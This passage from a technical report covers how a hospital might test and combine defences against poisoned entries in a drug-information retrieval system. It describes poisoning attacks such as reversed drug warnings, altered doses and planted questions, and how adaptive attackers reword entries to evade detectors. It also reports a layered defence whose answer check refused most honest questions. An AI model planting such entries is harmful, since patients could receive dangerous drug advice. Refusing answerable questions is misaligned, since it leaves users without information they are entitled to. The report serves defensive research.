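| Unsupported new claim | Pritelivir's approved use | Pritelivir prevents shingles | Accurate news of a drug that the reference lacks |
| Omission | A complete simvastatin record | The same record without its liver contraindications | A current record that no longer lists pregnancy |
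| Irrelevant planted text | A leaflet on missed doses | The same opening question, then an advertisement | A real leaflet made up of patients' questions |

The last column matters because a detector can look accurate when all the sound entries are ordinary. Real leaflets often contain questions such as "Can I take this with antibiotics?", so a detector that looks for copied questions might flag all of those leaflets. The test should also include corrections to old guidance, which contradict existing entries as a poisoned entry would. Kumar and Sahaym did not test whether any detector could separate planted text from legitimate corrections.

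A detector could do well on the test by noticing that someone had edited a record, so the test should also include harmless edits. For errors other than omissions, the hospital should add a copy of each original record with a harmless rewording. Deleting a contraindication makes a record shorter, so for omissions the hospital can delete a harmless line of similar length from another copy, or include accurate records that are equally short.

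The same person or program should write both the true and false versions. If pharmacists wrote the true entries and a language model wrote the false ones, the detector might learn to recognise the model's style. Using the same writer matters most for false entries written from scratch, which Amirshahi and colleagues found more damaging than accurate documents with their facts inverted. The hospital should include some of these entries in the test, each matched with a true entry that the same writer also wrote from scratch.

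Someone also has to check that each altered entry is false, but not obviously so. A pharmacist might change a dose to one that another guideline allows, or make an error so absurd that any reader would notice. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a poisoning benchmark whose entries are screened to remove obvious contradictions and versions with no real error, then given an independent medical review. At the hospital, a second pharmacist could judge the entries in random order without knowing which had changed.

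The team needs to keep the sound and altered versions of an entry in the same group when it divides the entries for fitting the detector, setting its threshold and testing it. If the sound version were in the anchor set and the altered version in the test set, the detector would be tested on text almost identical to text used to fit it.

Before testing a real detector, the hospital can look for remaining clues with two measures from Kumar and Sahaym. The first is the share of poisoned entries that contain the target question word for word. The second is the share whose word count falls within the middle 90% of word counts for sound entries. Kumar and Sahaym's medical test scored 100% on the first and 0% on the second, the worst possible result on both. A paired test should score close to 0% and 90%, apart from entries like entry 5 that are meant to contain a question.

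These two measures won't reveal every clue. They correctly indicated which of the four collections would be too easy, but for individual combinations of collection, attack and detector, they gave the wrong indication in 40 of 90 cases. The length measure also means little when every sound passage has the same number of words, as in the legal collection, where the team cut contracts into 150-word pieces.

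### An attacker who knows the detector

A fixed set of altered entries represents an attacker who never adapts. A real attacker could read the same papers as the hospital, or could question the assistant to find out whether a planted entry had got through and then revise the entry.

Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector on general questions against a simulated attacker, who could learn whether each passage got through and could reword it a limited number of times. The detector's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%. They then ran the same passages through other detectors.

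| Detector | Missed, fixed passages | Missed, revised passages | Sound passages flagged, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own detector | 3.0% | 97.7% | 1.8% |
| RAGuard | 16.2% | 89.7% | 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 36.8% | 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 6.9% | 48.7% |

TrustRAG held up best, but it flagged almost half of the sound passages. The attacker had revised the poisoned passages only to get past the team's own detector, so someone who targeted TrustRAG directly might get past it more often.

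Another experiment is closer to the hospital's worst case. The team changed only the target fact in real passages and matched their length to that of sound ones. In the medical collection, the system retrieved 95.8% of these altered passages, and the team's detector missed all of the retrieved ones. This is the best evidence here that a perfect score on templated attacks may be no guide to whether a detector will catch an entry such as a reversed drug warning. It doesn't show that every detector would fail completely, because the team had trained this one on templated attacks.

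The hospital could run its own test by giving a colleague the detector's full description and threshold, a copy of the system, and a few days to revise the altered entries. A revised entry should count as a success only if it still contains the false claim and the system still retrieves it, because some edits would evade the detector by making the entry harmless or impossible to find. In Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, removing both the question and the length clue left only 18% of planted passages retrievable.

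The copy of the knowledge base that contains the altered test entries must be separate from the live assistant. Otherwise, a patient could receive an answer based on a test entry, or someone could forget to delete one. The hospital should also keep the altered entries away from whoever tunes the detector, and write new ones for later tests.

### Counting misses by error type

A detector's overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness on one type of error. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested error detection on MEDEC and reported results separately for each type. The texts included 174 with errors in diagnosis, 168 in management, 58 in treatment, 57 in drug therapy and 18 in identifying the organism that caused an infection. A detector that missed every drug error but caught all the others would still catch 88% of the errors (418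 of 475).

The hospital cares most about drug errors, so it should report separate results for each of its five error types and for its 50 dangerous drugs. *MedErrBench* (2026), another set of clinical notes, has error categories defined by clinicians and labels for difficulty. It also separates detecting an error from finding the wrong sentence and correcting it. Finding the sentence would save the hospital time, because a pharmacist who receives a flagged 40-page guideline needs to know where to look.

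Each group also needs enough entries. If a detector misses none of *n* independent test entries, a rough 95% upper limit for its true miss rate is 3/*n*. With 18 entries, the true miss rate could still be about 17%. The limit falls to 5% with 60 entries and 1% with 300. Sixty pairs for each of the five errors would be a reasonable start, though 60 versions of the same simvastatin warning wouldn't count as independent.

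*Trustworthy RAG* (2026), which describes another poisoning detector, shows why the definition of a miss matters. Each run has 100 samples, about 15 of them poisoned. A sample counts as a miss even if the system never retrieved the poisoned document, so the detector could not have checked it. Another common rule is to count only retrieved documents.

Suppose a knowledge base contains 100 poisoned entries, the system retrieves 60 of them, and a detector catches 54 of those. The detector's miss rate is 10% of the retrieved poisoned entries, or 46% of all the poisoned entries. The hospital should judge a detector that works after retrieval by its miss rate among retrieved entries, and report the number retrieved beside it. A detector that screens entries before they join the knowledge base sees all of them, so the two rates are the same.

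### Good rankings and bad decisions

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks entries. Suppose a detector gives sound entries scores from 0.01 to 0.05 and poisoned ones scores from 0.10 to 0.30. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a hospital that flags only entries scoring above 0.50 will miss every poisoned one.

In the medical padding test, Kumar and Sahaym's detector missed 98.6% of planted passages at its set threshold, even though its AUROC was still 0.953. Lowering the threshold until the detector flagged 5% of sound passages would have cut the miss rate to 32.1%. A lower threshold would not have helped when the team removed both clues, because the AUROC then fell to about 0.5.

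The opposite mistake is to report a low miss rate without the false-positive rate, the share of sound entries that the detector flags. Twelve of the 21 evaluations in the survey omitted the false-positive rate for their threshold. Kumar and Sahaym measured false-positive rates for several detectors on general, medical, financial and legal text, using the original planted passages.

| Detector | Intended false-positive rate | Average over four collections | Medical collection |
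|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | None set | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| RAGDefender | None set | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Contradiction check based on ReliabilityRAG | None set | 42.0% | 18.5% |

DRS flagged about ten times as many sound passages as intended on average, and three and a half times as many in the medical collection. A threshold set to flag 1% of a sample of passages can flag a much larger share when the questions change. TrustRAG varied even more, flagging 1.4% of sound medical passages and 66.5% of sound financial ones. It missed only 0.9% of planted financial passages, but a filter that removes two-thirds of the sound text would almost certainly catch most of the false text too.

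The figures are limited because the team used only 40 test questions for each collection and one embedding model, and rewrote most of the detectors from their published descriptions. The team also set some thresholds from 200 or fewer sound passages. A threshold at the 99th percentile of 200 scores is roughly the second-highest score, so one odd passage can move it a long way. The hospital should use at least several hundred sound entries to set a 1% threshold, and check it on a separate group.

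Testing should also include running the whole assistant with no poisoned entries. Jung and colleagues did this with TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't answer from memory. TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. Accuracy could fall in the same way on questions about a new drug such as pritelivir.

### Why rare poisoning produces so many false alarms

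The base rate is the share of entries that are poisoned before screening. In most tests it is far higher than a hospital would expect in its own knowledge base, so a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in practice.

The graph check that Alber and colleagues ran on text from language models is a good example. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives a precision of 0.803, a recall of 0.919 and an accuracy (the share of all passages judged correctly) of 0.781. It doesn't give the false-positive rate, but that can be calculated from these three figures. The team did not report the results below, which are calculated from the published figures.

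Let *h* be the share of test passages that were harmful. The check missed 0.081*h*. A precision of 0.803 means 0.197/0.803 false flags for every correct one, so the false flags make up 0.919*h* × 0.197/0.803, or about 0.2255*h*. Together, these two kinds of error must equal the 21.9% of passages that the check got wrong:

$$0.081h + 0.2255h = 0.219 \qquad h \approx 0.7145$$

About 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful. Dividing the false flags by the share of sound passages gives the false-positive rate:

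$$\frac{0.2255h}{1-h} \approx 0.564$$

The check flagged about 56% of sound passages. Rounding in the published figures could move this by about one percentage point either way.

Because 71% of the passages were harmful, even a useless detector would have scored well. One that flagged every passage would have had a precision of 0.71, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.83, compared with 0.857 for the actual check.

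Now suppose the hospital has 10,000 entries and 100 of them are poisoned, a base rate of 1%. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

The first row of the table applies this to Alber's check. The second uses the supplement's "Manual" row, which implies a false-positive rate of about 22% on what appears to be a different set of passages. The last two rows are hypothetical screens with the same recall as Alber's check.

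| False-positive rate | Poisoned entries caught | Sound entries flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 92 | About 5,600 | 1.6% |
| 22% | 93 | About 2,200 | 4% |
| 5% | 92 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 92 | 99 | 48% |

If a pharmacist spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing the first screen's flags would take about 470 hours and reviewing the third's about 49. Five out of six flags from the third screen would still be false, which is acceptable for a single review of a whole knowledge base but could wear reviewers down if it continued every week.

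The calculation assumes that the check would have the same recall and false-positive rate on stored entries as on the test passages, which language models wrote. Reviewers judged whether those passages were harmful, so flagging a harmless mistake may have counted as a false alarm. The 1% base rate is also invented. If only ten of 10,000 entries were poisoned, the 5% screen would catch about nine of them and flag about 500 sound entries.

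Many of the false alarms probably come from treating claims missing from the graph as false. The hospital's "not covered" verdict would separate these claims from the contradictions, so a pharmacist could review the contradictions first.

The base rate also depends on whether the detector checks the whole knowledge base or only retrieved passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, about 2% of the documents in each collection were poisoned, but the share among passages retrieved for the test questions ranged from 9% to 75%. An attacker writes entries to match certain questions, so a flag on a passage retrieved for one of those questions is more likely to be correct. Most real questions will retrieve no poisoned passages, so any flag raised for them will be a false alarm.

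### Choosing the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an entry is poisoned. Accepting it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is ρ times as costly as a false alarm, holding the entry is cheaper when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

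If the pharmacists decide that missing a false methotrexate dose is 20 times as bad as holding up a sound entry, they should hold any entry with at least a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being poisoned. For an entry about a mild skin cream, they might treat the two errors as equally bad (ρ = 1) and hold it only if the chance is at least 50%.

The rule works only if the detector's scores are real probabilities at the hospital's own base rate. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their detector on passages of which 34.3% were poisoned. If the base rate were 1%, a score of 0.8 from that detector would mean only about a 7% probability of poisoning, even if the original calibration had been perfect. A standard formula corrects for the difference in base rates, but in their tests it left the loss from errors unchanged on medical and financial text and increased it on legal text.

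An easy test can't show which threshold is best either. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, a fixed threshold of 0.5, the cost-based threshold and a version adjusted for trust in the source gave the same decisions. The detector had given almost every passage a score close to 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold made no difference.

Until the hospital has scores it can trust as probabilities, it could set the threshold by how many flags its staff can review. If it imports 200 abstracts a night and a pharmacist can read ten flagged ones each morning, it can handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. It should then compare the detectors' miss rates for each error type at that false-positive rate. If the best detector still misses half of the changed doses, the hospital has to improve its dosing table or find more time for review, because a threshold that catches more of them would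 also produce more false positives.

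## Combining the checks and dealing with flagged entries

The structured check and the embedding screen miss different kinds of error, so the hospital needs both, and some control over who can add or change entries. The table shows each method's expected result for the five example entries. It assumes that the reference is current and includes a dosing table, and that the structured check also searches drug records for missing contraindications. "Source control" means approving the people and publishers who can supply entries, and logging every change.

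| Entry | Structured check | Embedding screen | Retrieved-passage screen | Source control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reversed warning | Caught: the reference lists the contraindication | Missed: sound entries use nearly the same words | Depends: sound passages about the two drugs must outnumber it | Depends: it would pass if it came from a stolen staff account |
| 2. Daily methotrexate | Caught: the dosing table gives a weekly dose for arthritis | Missed: only one word is wrong | Depends: other retrieved passages must give the weekly dose | Depends: a second person must check the typing |
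| 3. Invented benefit | Depends: the verdict is "not covered", so someone must follow it up | Depends: the anchors may or may not include similar antivirals | Missed: few other passages discuss the drug | Depends: an invented author is easy to expose, but a real journal looks sound |
| 4. Deleted contraindication | Caught: the search finds the gap | Missed: most of the record is unchanged | Missed: the remaining text contradicts nothing | Depends: the log shows the deletion, but someone must read it |
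| 5. Planted question | Depends: it contains no drug claim, so it is "not covered" | Caught: most of the text is off the subject | Depends: the other passages must answer the question | Depends: outsiders may or may not be able to submit text |

Source control is marked "depends" in every row because it checks who supplied an entry, regardless of what the entry contains. It would stop all five if they came from people without permission to add or change entries.

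These are predictions based on how the methods work. None of the medical studies discussed so far ran a structured check and an embedding screen on the same poisoned knowledge base. Alber and colleagues checked text from language models against a graph, while Xian and colleagues screened planted entries in medical text stores, so their detection rates aren't comparable. The hospital could compare the two checks itself by running both on its paired test entries and recording which entries each one caught.

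The overlap between the two sets of misses decides how much a second check adds. Suppose the hospital flags an entry whenever either check does. If the checks make their mistakes independently, with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the combined rates are

$$m = m_1 m_2 \qquad f = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

For reversed warnings, the structured check might miss 20% and the embedding screen 90%, with each flagging 5% of sound entries. Together they would miss 18% and flag 9.75% of sound entries. Adding the embedding screen would nearly double the false alarms and catch only two more of every 100 reversed warnings, although it could be well worth adding for planted advertisements. The formula also underestimates the combined miss rate for new drugs, because both checks perform poorly on them and will tend to miss the same entries.

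### A layered defence for building regulations

The closest evidence on combining checks comes from construction. In a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), Yingyan He tested three layers of defence on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. Like drug labels, these rules contain exact values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and official amendments change them.

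The system used LightRAG, which retrieves passages and builds a graph from them, with a short description of each item and relationship. For the defence tests, the attacker planted five passages for each of 72 questions and none for another 78. The system answered every question three times. An attack succeeded if the answer included the attacker's value, left out the correct one, and was not a refusal. The criteria for judging the defence were recorded before the first attack.

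The first layer, a source filter, ranks passages partly by whether their document is on an approved list and matches its recorded hash. The second compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 authoritative values and removes any relation that conflicts with the table. In the third, a natural language inference model compares each sentence of the answer with the passages it cites. If the model can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

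The thesis reports all eight combinations of the layers, which makes it possible to see what each one adds.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Value table | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
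| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and value table | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Value table and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 15–32% |

(The last range follows from the thesis's statement that every combination with the answer check lost 58 to 74 percentage points on the other questions.)

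No attack succeeded against the full defence, but it refused about 80% of the targeted questions and answered only 17% correctly, which is worse than having no defence. In the main run, the inference model never identified a contradiction. Every refusal came from a verdict that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted a sentence. With all three layers on, the system also withheld 73% of its answers to questions that nobody had attacked.

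The source filter also helped less when the answer check was already in place. It raised the share of correct answers to targeted questions by 43.5 percentage points in an undefended system, but by only 14.8 points in one that had the check. Testing each layer alone and adding up the benefits can therefore overstate the protection they give together, so a hospital needs to test the combination it plans to use.

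The value table is the layer most like a structured check, and it made no measurable difference, partly because it covered only about half the questions and partly because the planted text disputed where a rule applied instead of giving a different number. A medical equivalent would be a false claim that the 20 mg limit on simvastatin with amlodipine applies only to patients over 75. The number is right, so a table that doesn't record which patients the limit applies to would not catch the error. When the table found a conflict, the layer removed only a relation in the graph and left the planted passage available to the language model.

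This result therefore doesn't show that a dosing table would miss entry 2, which gives a conflicting frequency. The hospital's check would also hold the whole entry before it reached the knowledge base. The result still shows that the table needs to record which patients each dose applies to, and that an attacker can target its gaps. One version of the attack moved the false value to a measurement that the table lacked, though this was possible for only 32 of the 72 questions and worked no better than the ordinary attack.

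The source filter did best, though it didn't assess whether any passage was true. It excluded the planted passages because their documents weren't on the approved list. An approved list would suit the hospital's labels and protocols, but no one can list tonight's journal abstracts in advance. The filter's performance also depended on its settings. A variant that used a different part of the graph lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on an unpoisoned store.

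A few attacks still succeeded with the filter on, even though no planted passage reached the model. For two of these questions, He captured everything the model received and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions, which the system had generated when it indexed the planted documents. A genuine amendment that was missing from the approved list got through in the same way. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with three when the amendment wasn't in the store. The filter acted too late, after the contents of unapproved documents had spread into the graph, so a hospital should approve an entry before indexing it.

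Three more cases used invented notices that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers repeated the invented value as current, but many also gave the true value as the older rule, so the scoring counted those as correct. An answer that gives methotrexate's weekly dose and then claims that a new label has changed it to daily would pass a check that only looks for the right dose. The hospital's answer check should test every dose in the answer and any claim that one dose replaces another.

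The percentages come from one system with one language model and 850 passages, and the eight combinations were tested against only one kind of attack. These results can't be used to predict how well the same layers would protect a medical knowledge base.

### An order for the hospital's checks

When a check fails, the hospital can block the entry or answer, quarantine the entry (keep it out of the knowledge base until someone decides whether to add it), or let it through with a warning. The first three steps below happen before an entry is indexed, and the last two happen when someone asks a question.

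| Step | Result | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source and edit history | The hash is wrong or the account has no permission | Block | Security staff |
| | A permitted user has changed or deleted safety information | Quarantine | A second person responsible for the document |
| 2. Embedding screen | An abstract or upload is unusual | Quarantine | A librarian, then a pharmacist if the text makes medical claims |
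| | A verified official label is unusual | Warn | A librarian, by sampling |
| 3. Structured check | A high-risk claim is contradicted | Quarantine | A pharmacist |
| | A high-risk claim is not covered | Separate queue | A pharmacist who specialises in drug information |
| 4. Retrieved-passage screen | Passages conflict on one of the 50 drugs | Withhold a direct answer and show the label | A pharmacist, afterwards |
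| | Passages conflict on a lower-risk subject | Warn the user that sources differ | Nobody, unless it recurs |
| 5. Answer check | The answer contradicts the reference | Block the answer and show the label | A pharmacist, afterwards |
| | The reference does not cover the answer | Warn | Nobody, unless the claim is high-risk |

Source checks come first because they take little work and give clear results. If a label's hash is wrong, staff can download the file again without deciding whether its contents are true. The embedding screen also takes little work, and it can remove obvious advertisements before the hospital spends time extracting claims. Every entry that passes the screen should still go through the structured check, since entries 1 and 2 would both pass the screen.

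The structured check first covers interactions, contraindications and doses for the 50 listed drugs. If an entry contradicts the reference, the hospital should quarantine it rather than delete it automatically, because the reference may be out of date. If the flagged entry is already in the live store, the hospital should stop retrieving it during the review. It should also confirm that the current label is still retrievable, so that the assistant has information about the drug while the entry is hidden.

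The last two steps are for entries that got past the earlier steps, and for wrong answers that the model produces from sound entries. The answer check should use the reference and the dosing table. It shouldn't withhold every sentence that an inference model can't confirm, because that rule made the construction system refuse most honest questions. Withholding only the contradictions that the same inference model detected wouldn't have helped, because it detected none.

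### Why "not covered" needs its own queue

The pharmacist has to choose between two statements when the reference contradicts a claim, but has to find another source when the reference does not cover the claim, as with the one in entry 3.

Zhu and colleagues' prescription checker makes a similar separation. When a rule depends on a patient's kidney function and the record doesn't include it, the system lists an "information gap" separately from its findings and doesn't guess whether the prescription is safe. A knowledge-base screener could also list the claims it has no coverage for and note what is missing for each, such as "no dosing rule for this lymphoma" or "drug absent from the reference".

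The pharmacist should work through this queue in order of possible harm, not date. A report of a new fatal interaction goes near the top because holding it for a month could hurt somebody, and the hospital might show the warning at once, marked as unconfirmed. A claim that a dangerous combination is now safe also goes near the top, but it can stay out of the knowledge base while it waits. If nobody can confirm a claim by a set date, the pharmacist should remove it from the queue and keep it out of the knowledge base, or the queue will keep growing.

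### Keeping track of sources and edits

For each entry, the hospital should record its source, its version, who added it, who approved it, and which version of the conversion script processed it. Zhu and colleagues also store the document, section and exact source text with every fact they extract, so a reviewer can compare a suspicious dose with the original sentence without searching a 40-page label.

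The edit history needs to include deletions, and people who can edit entries shouldn't be able to change the history. A second person should approve any edit that removes a contraindication, lowers a severity rating or changes a dose. The nightly import can also check whether journals have retracted any papers already in the store, which would have caught the *Cureus* paper on bixonimania after its retraction.

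Recent advice for health systems supports most of these measures, though it rarely discusses knowledge bases in detail. Goh and colleagues recommend documenting the sources, curation and quality filters behind a clinical model's training data, and compare this to the rules that make drug manufacturers disclose the origin of their ingredients. They want hospital security staff to verify the documents themselves. They also recommend escalating a model that fails these checks, not just rejecting it, because the failure could be a sign of an attack. The same reasoning applies to entries, since security staff who only block one forged label may miss others from the same account.

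Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, argue that hospitals must validate three properties of a RAG system: the quality of its retrieval, how current its sources are, and whether its citations support its answers. They also recommend that consequential actions by AI agents be reversible. Their article is an opinion piece by researchers, so its recommendations are not binding. The thesis by He cites a 2024 profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which counts data poisoning as an information-security risk and links it to actions on governance, provenance and testing.

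### What too many flags do to reviewers

Hospitals have long had a similar problem with prescribing software. It interrupts doctors and pharmacists with alerts about drug interactions, and they dismiss most of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 (92%).

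In about 60% of overrides, doctors said they would follow the alert's advice while continuing with the prescription, though the figures don't show whether they did. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%).

*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* links high override rates to the alerts' low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites an earlier study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's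 visit.

A pharmacist reviewing entries has more time than a doctor writing a prescription, so these rates may not apply to the hospital's flags. But the flags would have the same weaknesses. If most of them concern trivial differences between databases, the pharmacist will learn to clear them quickly and may clear entry 2 with the rest.

Better checks can reduce false alarms without missing more errors. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the hospital's existing rule-based system raised 23 false alarms, as calculated from its precision and recall. The new system raised nine and found one more real problem. A hospital can also merge flags that have the same cause, such as those on 30 abstracts marked "not covered" because the reference doesn't include pritelivir.

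Each flag should show the disputed sentence, the conflicting fact and the source of each. The hospital could occasionally add a known false entry to the queue to check that reviewers are still paying attention, with a technical block that keeps the entry out of the live store even if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers start to approve these entries, the queue is too long or the flags are too poor.

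### Finding the entries behind a wrong answer

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a wrong answer that a user reports. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses such a report to look for the entries responsible. It retrieves the five entries closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one would lead to the reported answer. It removes those that would and retrieves again, until it has found five entries that would not. The search is repeated because removing entries may move other planted ones into the top five.

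The operator can then ask the original question again. If the system still gives the same wrong answer, the team concludes that poisoning was not the cause and that the error probably came from the model. In tests on general questions, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the sound ones. It can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one.

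RAGForensics prompts the language model to ignore whether the entry and the answer are true. This is useful when the model has learned something false, but it is risky for a hospital. If a patient reported the correct warning about simvastatin and clarithromycin as an error, RAGForensics would search for entries that support the warning, find the FDA label, and recommend removing it. A pharmacist should confirm that an answer is wrong before anyone traces it to an entry.

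Several of the same researchers later built RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). They report that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a planted entry and the false answer, although RAGForensics withstood two kinds of disguise in its own evaluation. RAGOrigin first ranks entries by similarity to the question and tries them in batches, stopping once half of the batches no longer reproduce the wrong answer. It then gives each entry *u* in those batches a score:

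$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

*ES* is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the question. *SC* measures how well a language model can predict the question after reading the entry, and *GC* measures how well it can then predict the wrong answer. The bars mean that the program has put the three on a common scale. The program then divides the entries into two groups by score and treats the higher group as poisoned. Like RAGDefender's clustering, this split always labels some entries as poisoned, even when none are, so it too needs a confirmed poisoning to start from.

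TRACE, described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for a planted answer before the system replies. It measures how strongly each word in the retrieved passages pushes the model towards beginning a reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the influential words that recur in several passages, then repeats the measurement with each of those words as the target in place of that phrase. If influential words still recur, TRACE flags the set of passages. These words often reveal the attacker's intended answer.

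With balanced settings, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned sets and 13% of sound ones, and named at least part of the planted answer in about 81% of the poisoned cases. It caught more attacks than RAGForensics in seven of nine comparisons and tied in the other two, and it was faster in all nine. But these comparisons used the settings that favour catching attacks over avoiding false alarms, and did not include false-positive rates.

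TRACE's false alarms would matter in medicine because a hospital's passages about a well-known interaction would usually agree with one another. When Chen, Chen and colleagues tested 17 sets in which at least three sound passages supported the right answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39%, though 17 sets are too few for a precise estimate. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of commercial models generally don't provide.

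### Removing an entry and repairing the damage

These tools trace an answer back to the entries it used. After confirming that an entry is poisoned, the hospital also has to find every answer that used it, which requires a log. For each answer, the system should record the time, the question, the model version, and the identity and version of every entry it gave to the model.

Suppose the daily methotrexate entry was live for 12 days and, according to the log, the system retrieved it for 40 questions. A pharmacist reads the 40 answers and finds that 15 repeated the daily dose. The hospital can then contact the people who received those 15 answers, starting with patients, who are less likely than pharmacists to have noticed the mistake. Without the log, staff could rerun old questions on a saved copy of the store, but the model might not give the same answers. Because the questions may contain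 medical details, few people should have access to the log.

Removing the entry means removing everything the system made from it, including its embedding, saved answers, and extracted triples, along with any place it has in the anchor set. In the construction experiment, the system mixed the contents of several documents into descriptions that didn't record their sources. Deleting the original passage from a store like that might leave the false claim in place, so the hospital would have to rebuild the descriptions from sound documents.

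If one account or script produced many poisoned entries, it may be safer to restore the whole store to a version from before the first of them. A rollback also undoes every legitimate update since then, including new warnings. The hospital should keep a list of those updates and run them through the checks again before reapplying them. It should first close the route the attacker used, or the next import could bring the same entries back.

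Removing a false entry can leave a gap in the knowledge base. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest adding a correct text, written so that the system will retrieve it for the affected question. For a drug question, a passage from the current label would be the natural choice. The new text may resemble a planted one because both target a particular question, so it should go through the same approval as any other entry. Staff should then ask the original question in several wordings and check that the answers are correct.

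A confirmed case is also a reason to search for others. The hospital can start with every entry from the same account, source or import, then look for entries that make the same claim in different words. It should keep the poisoned text in a separate, restricted store as evidence and as a test case for the detectors.

The hospital should rescan stored entries whenever the material it checks them against changes. A new label may contradict a protocol that was correct last month. Once the reference covers pritelivir, the hospital should recheck every claim about the drug that was marked "not covered", including any that a pharmacist accepted on weak evidence. If the hospital changes its embedding model, it should repeat the embedding screen on the whole store. For most reference updates, though, a program can recheck only the entries that mention the affected drugs, which keeps the new flags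 few enough for the pharmacists to read.
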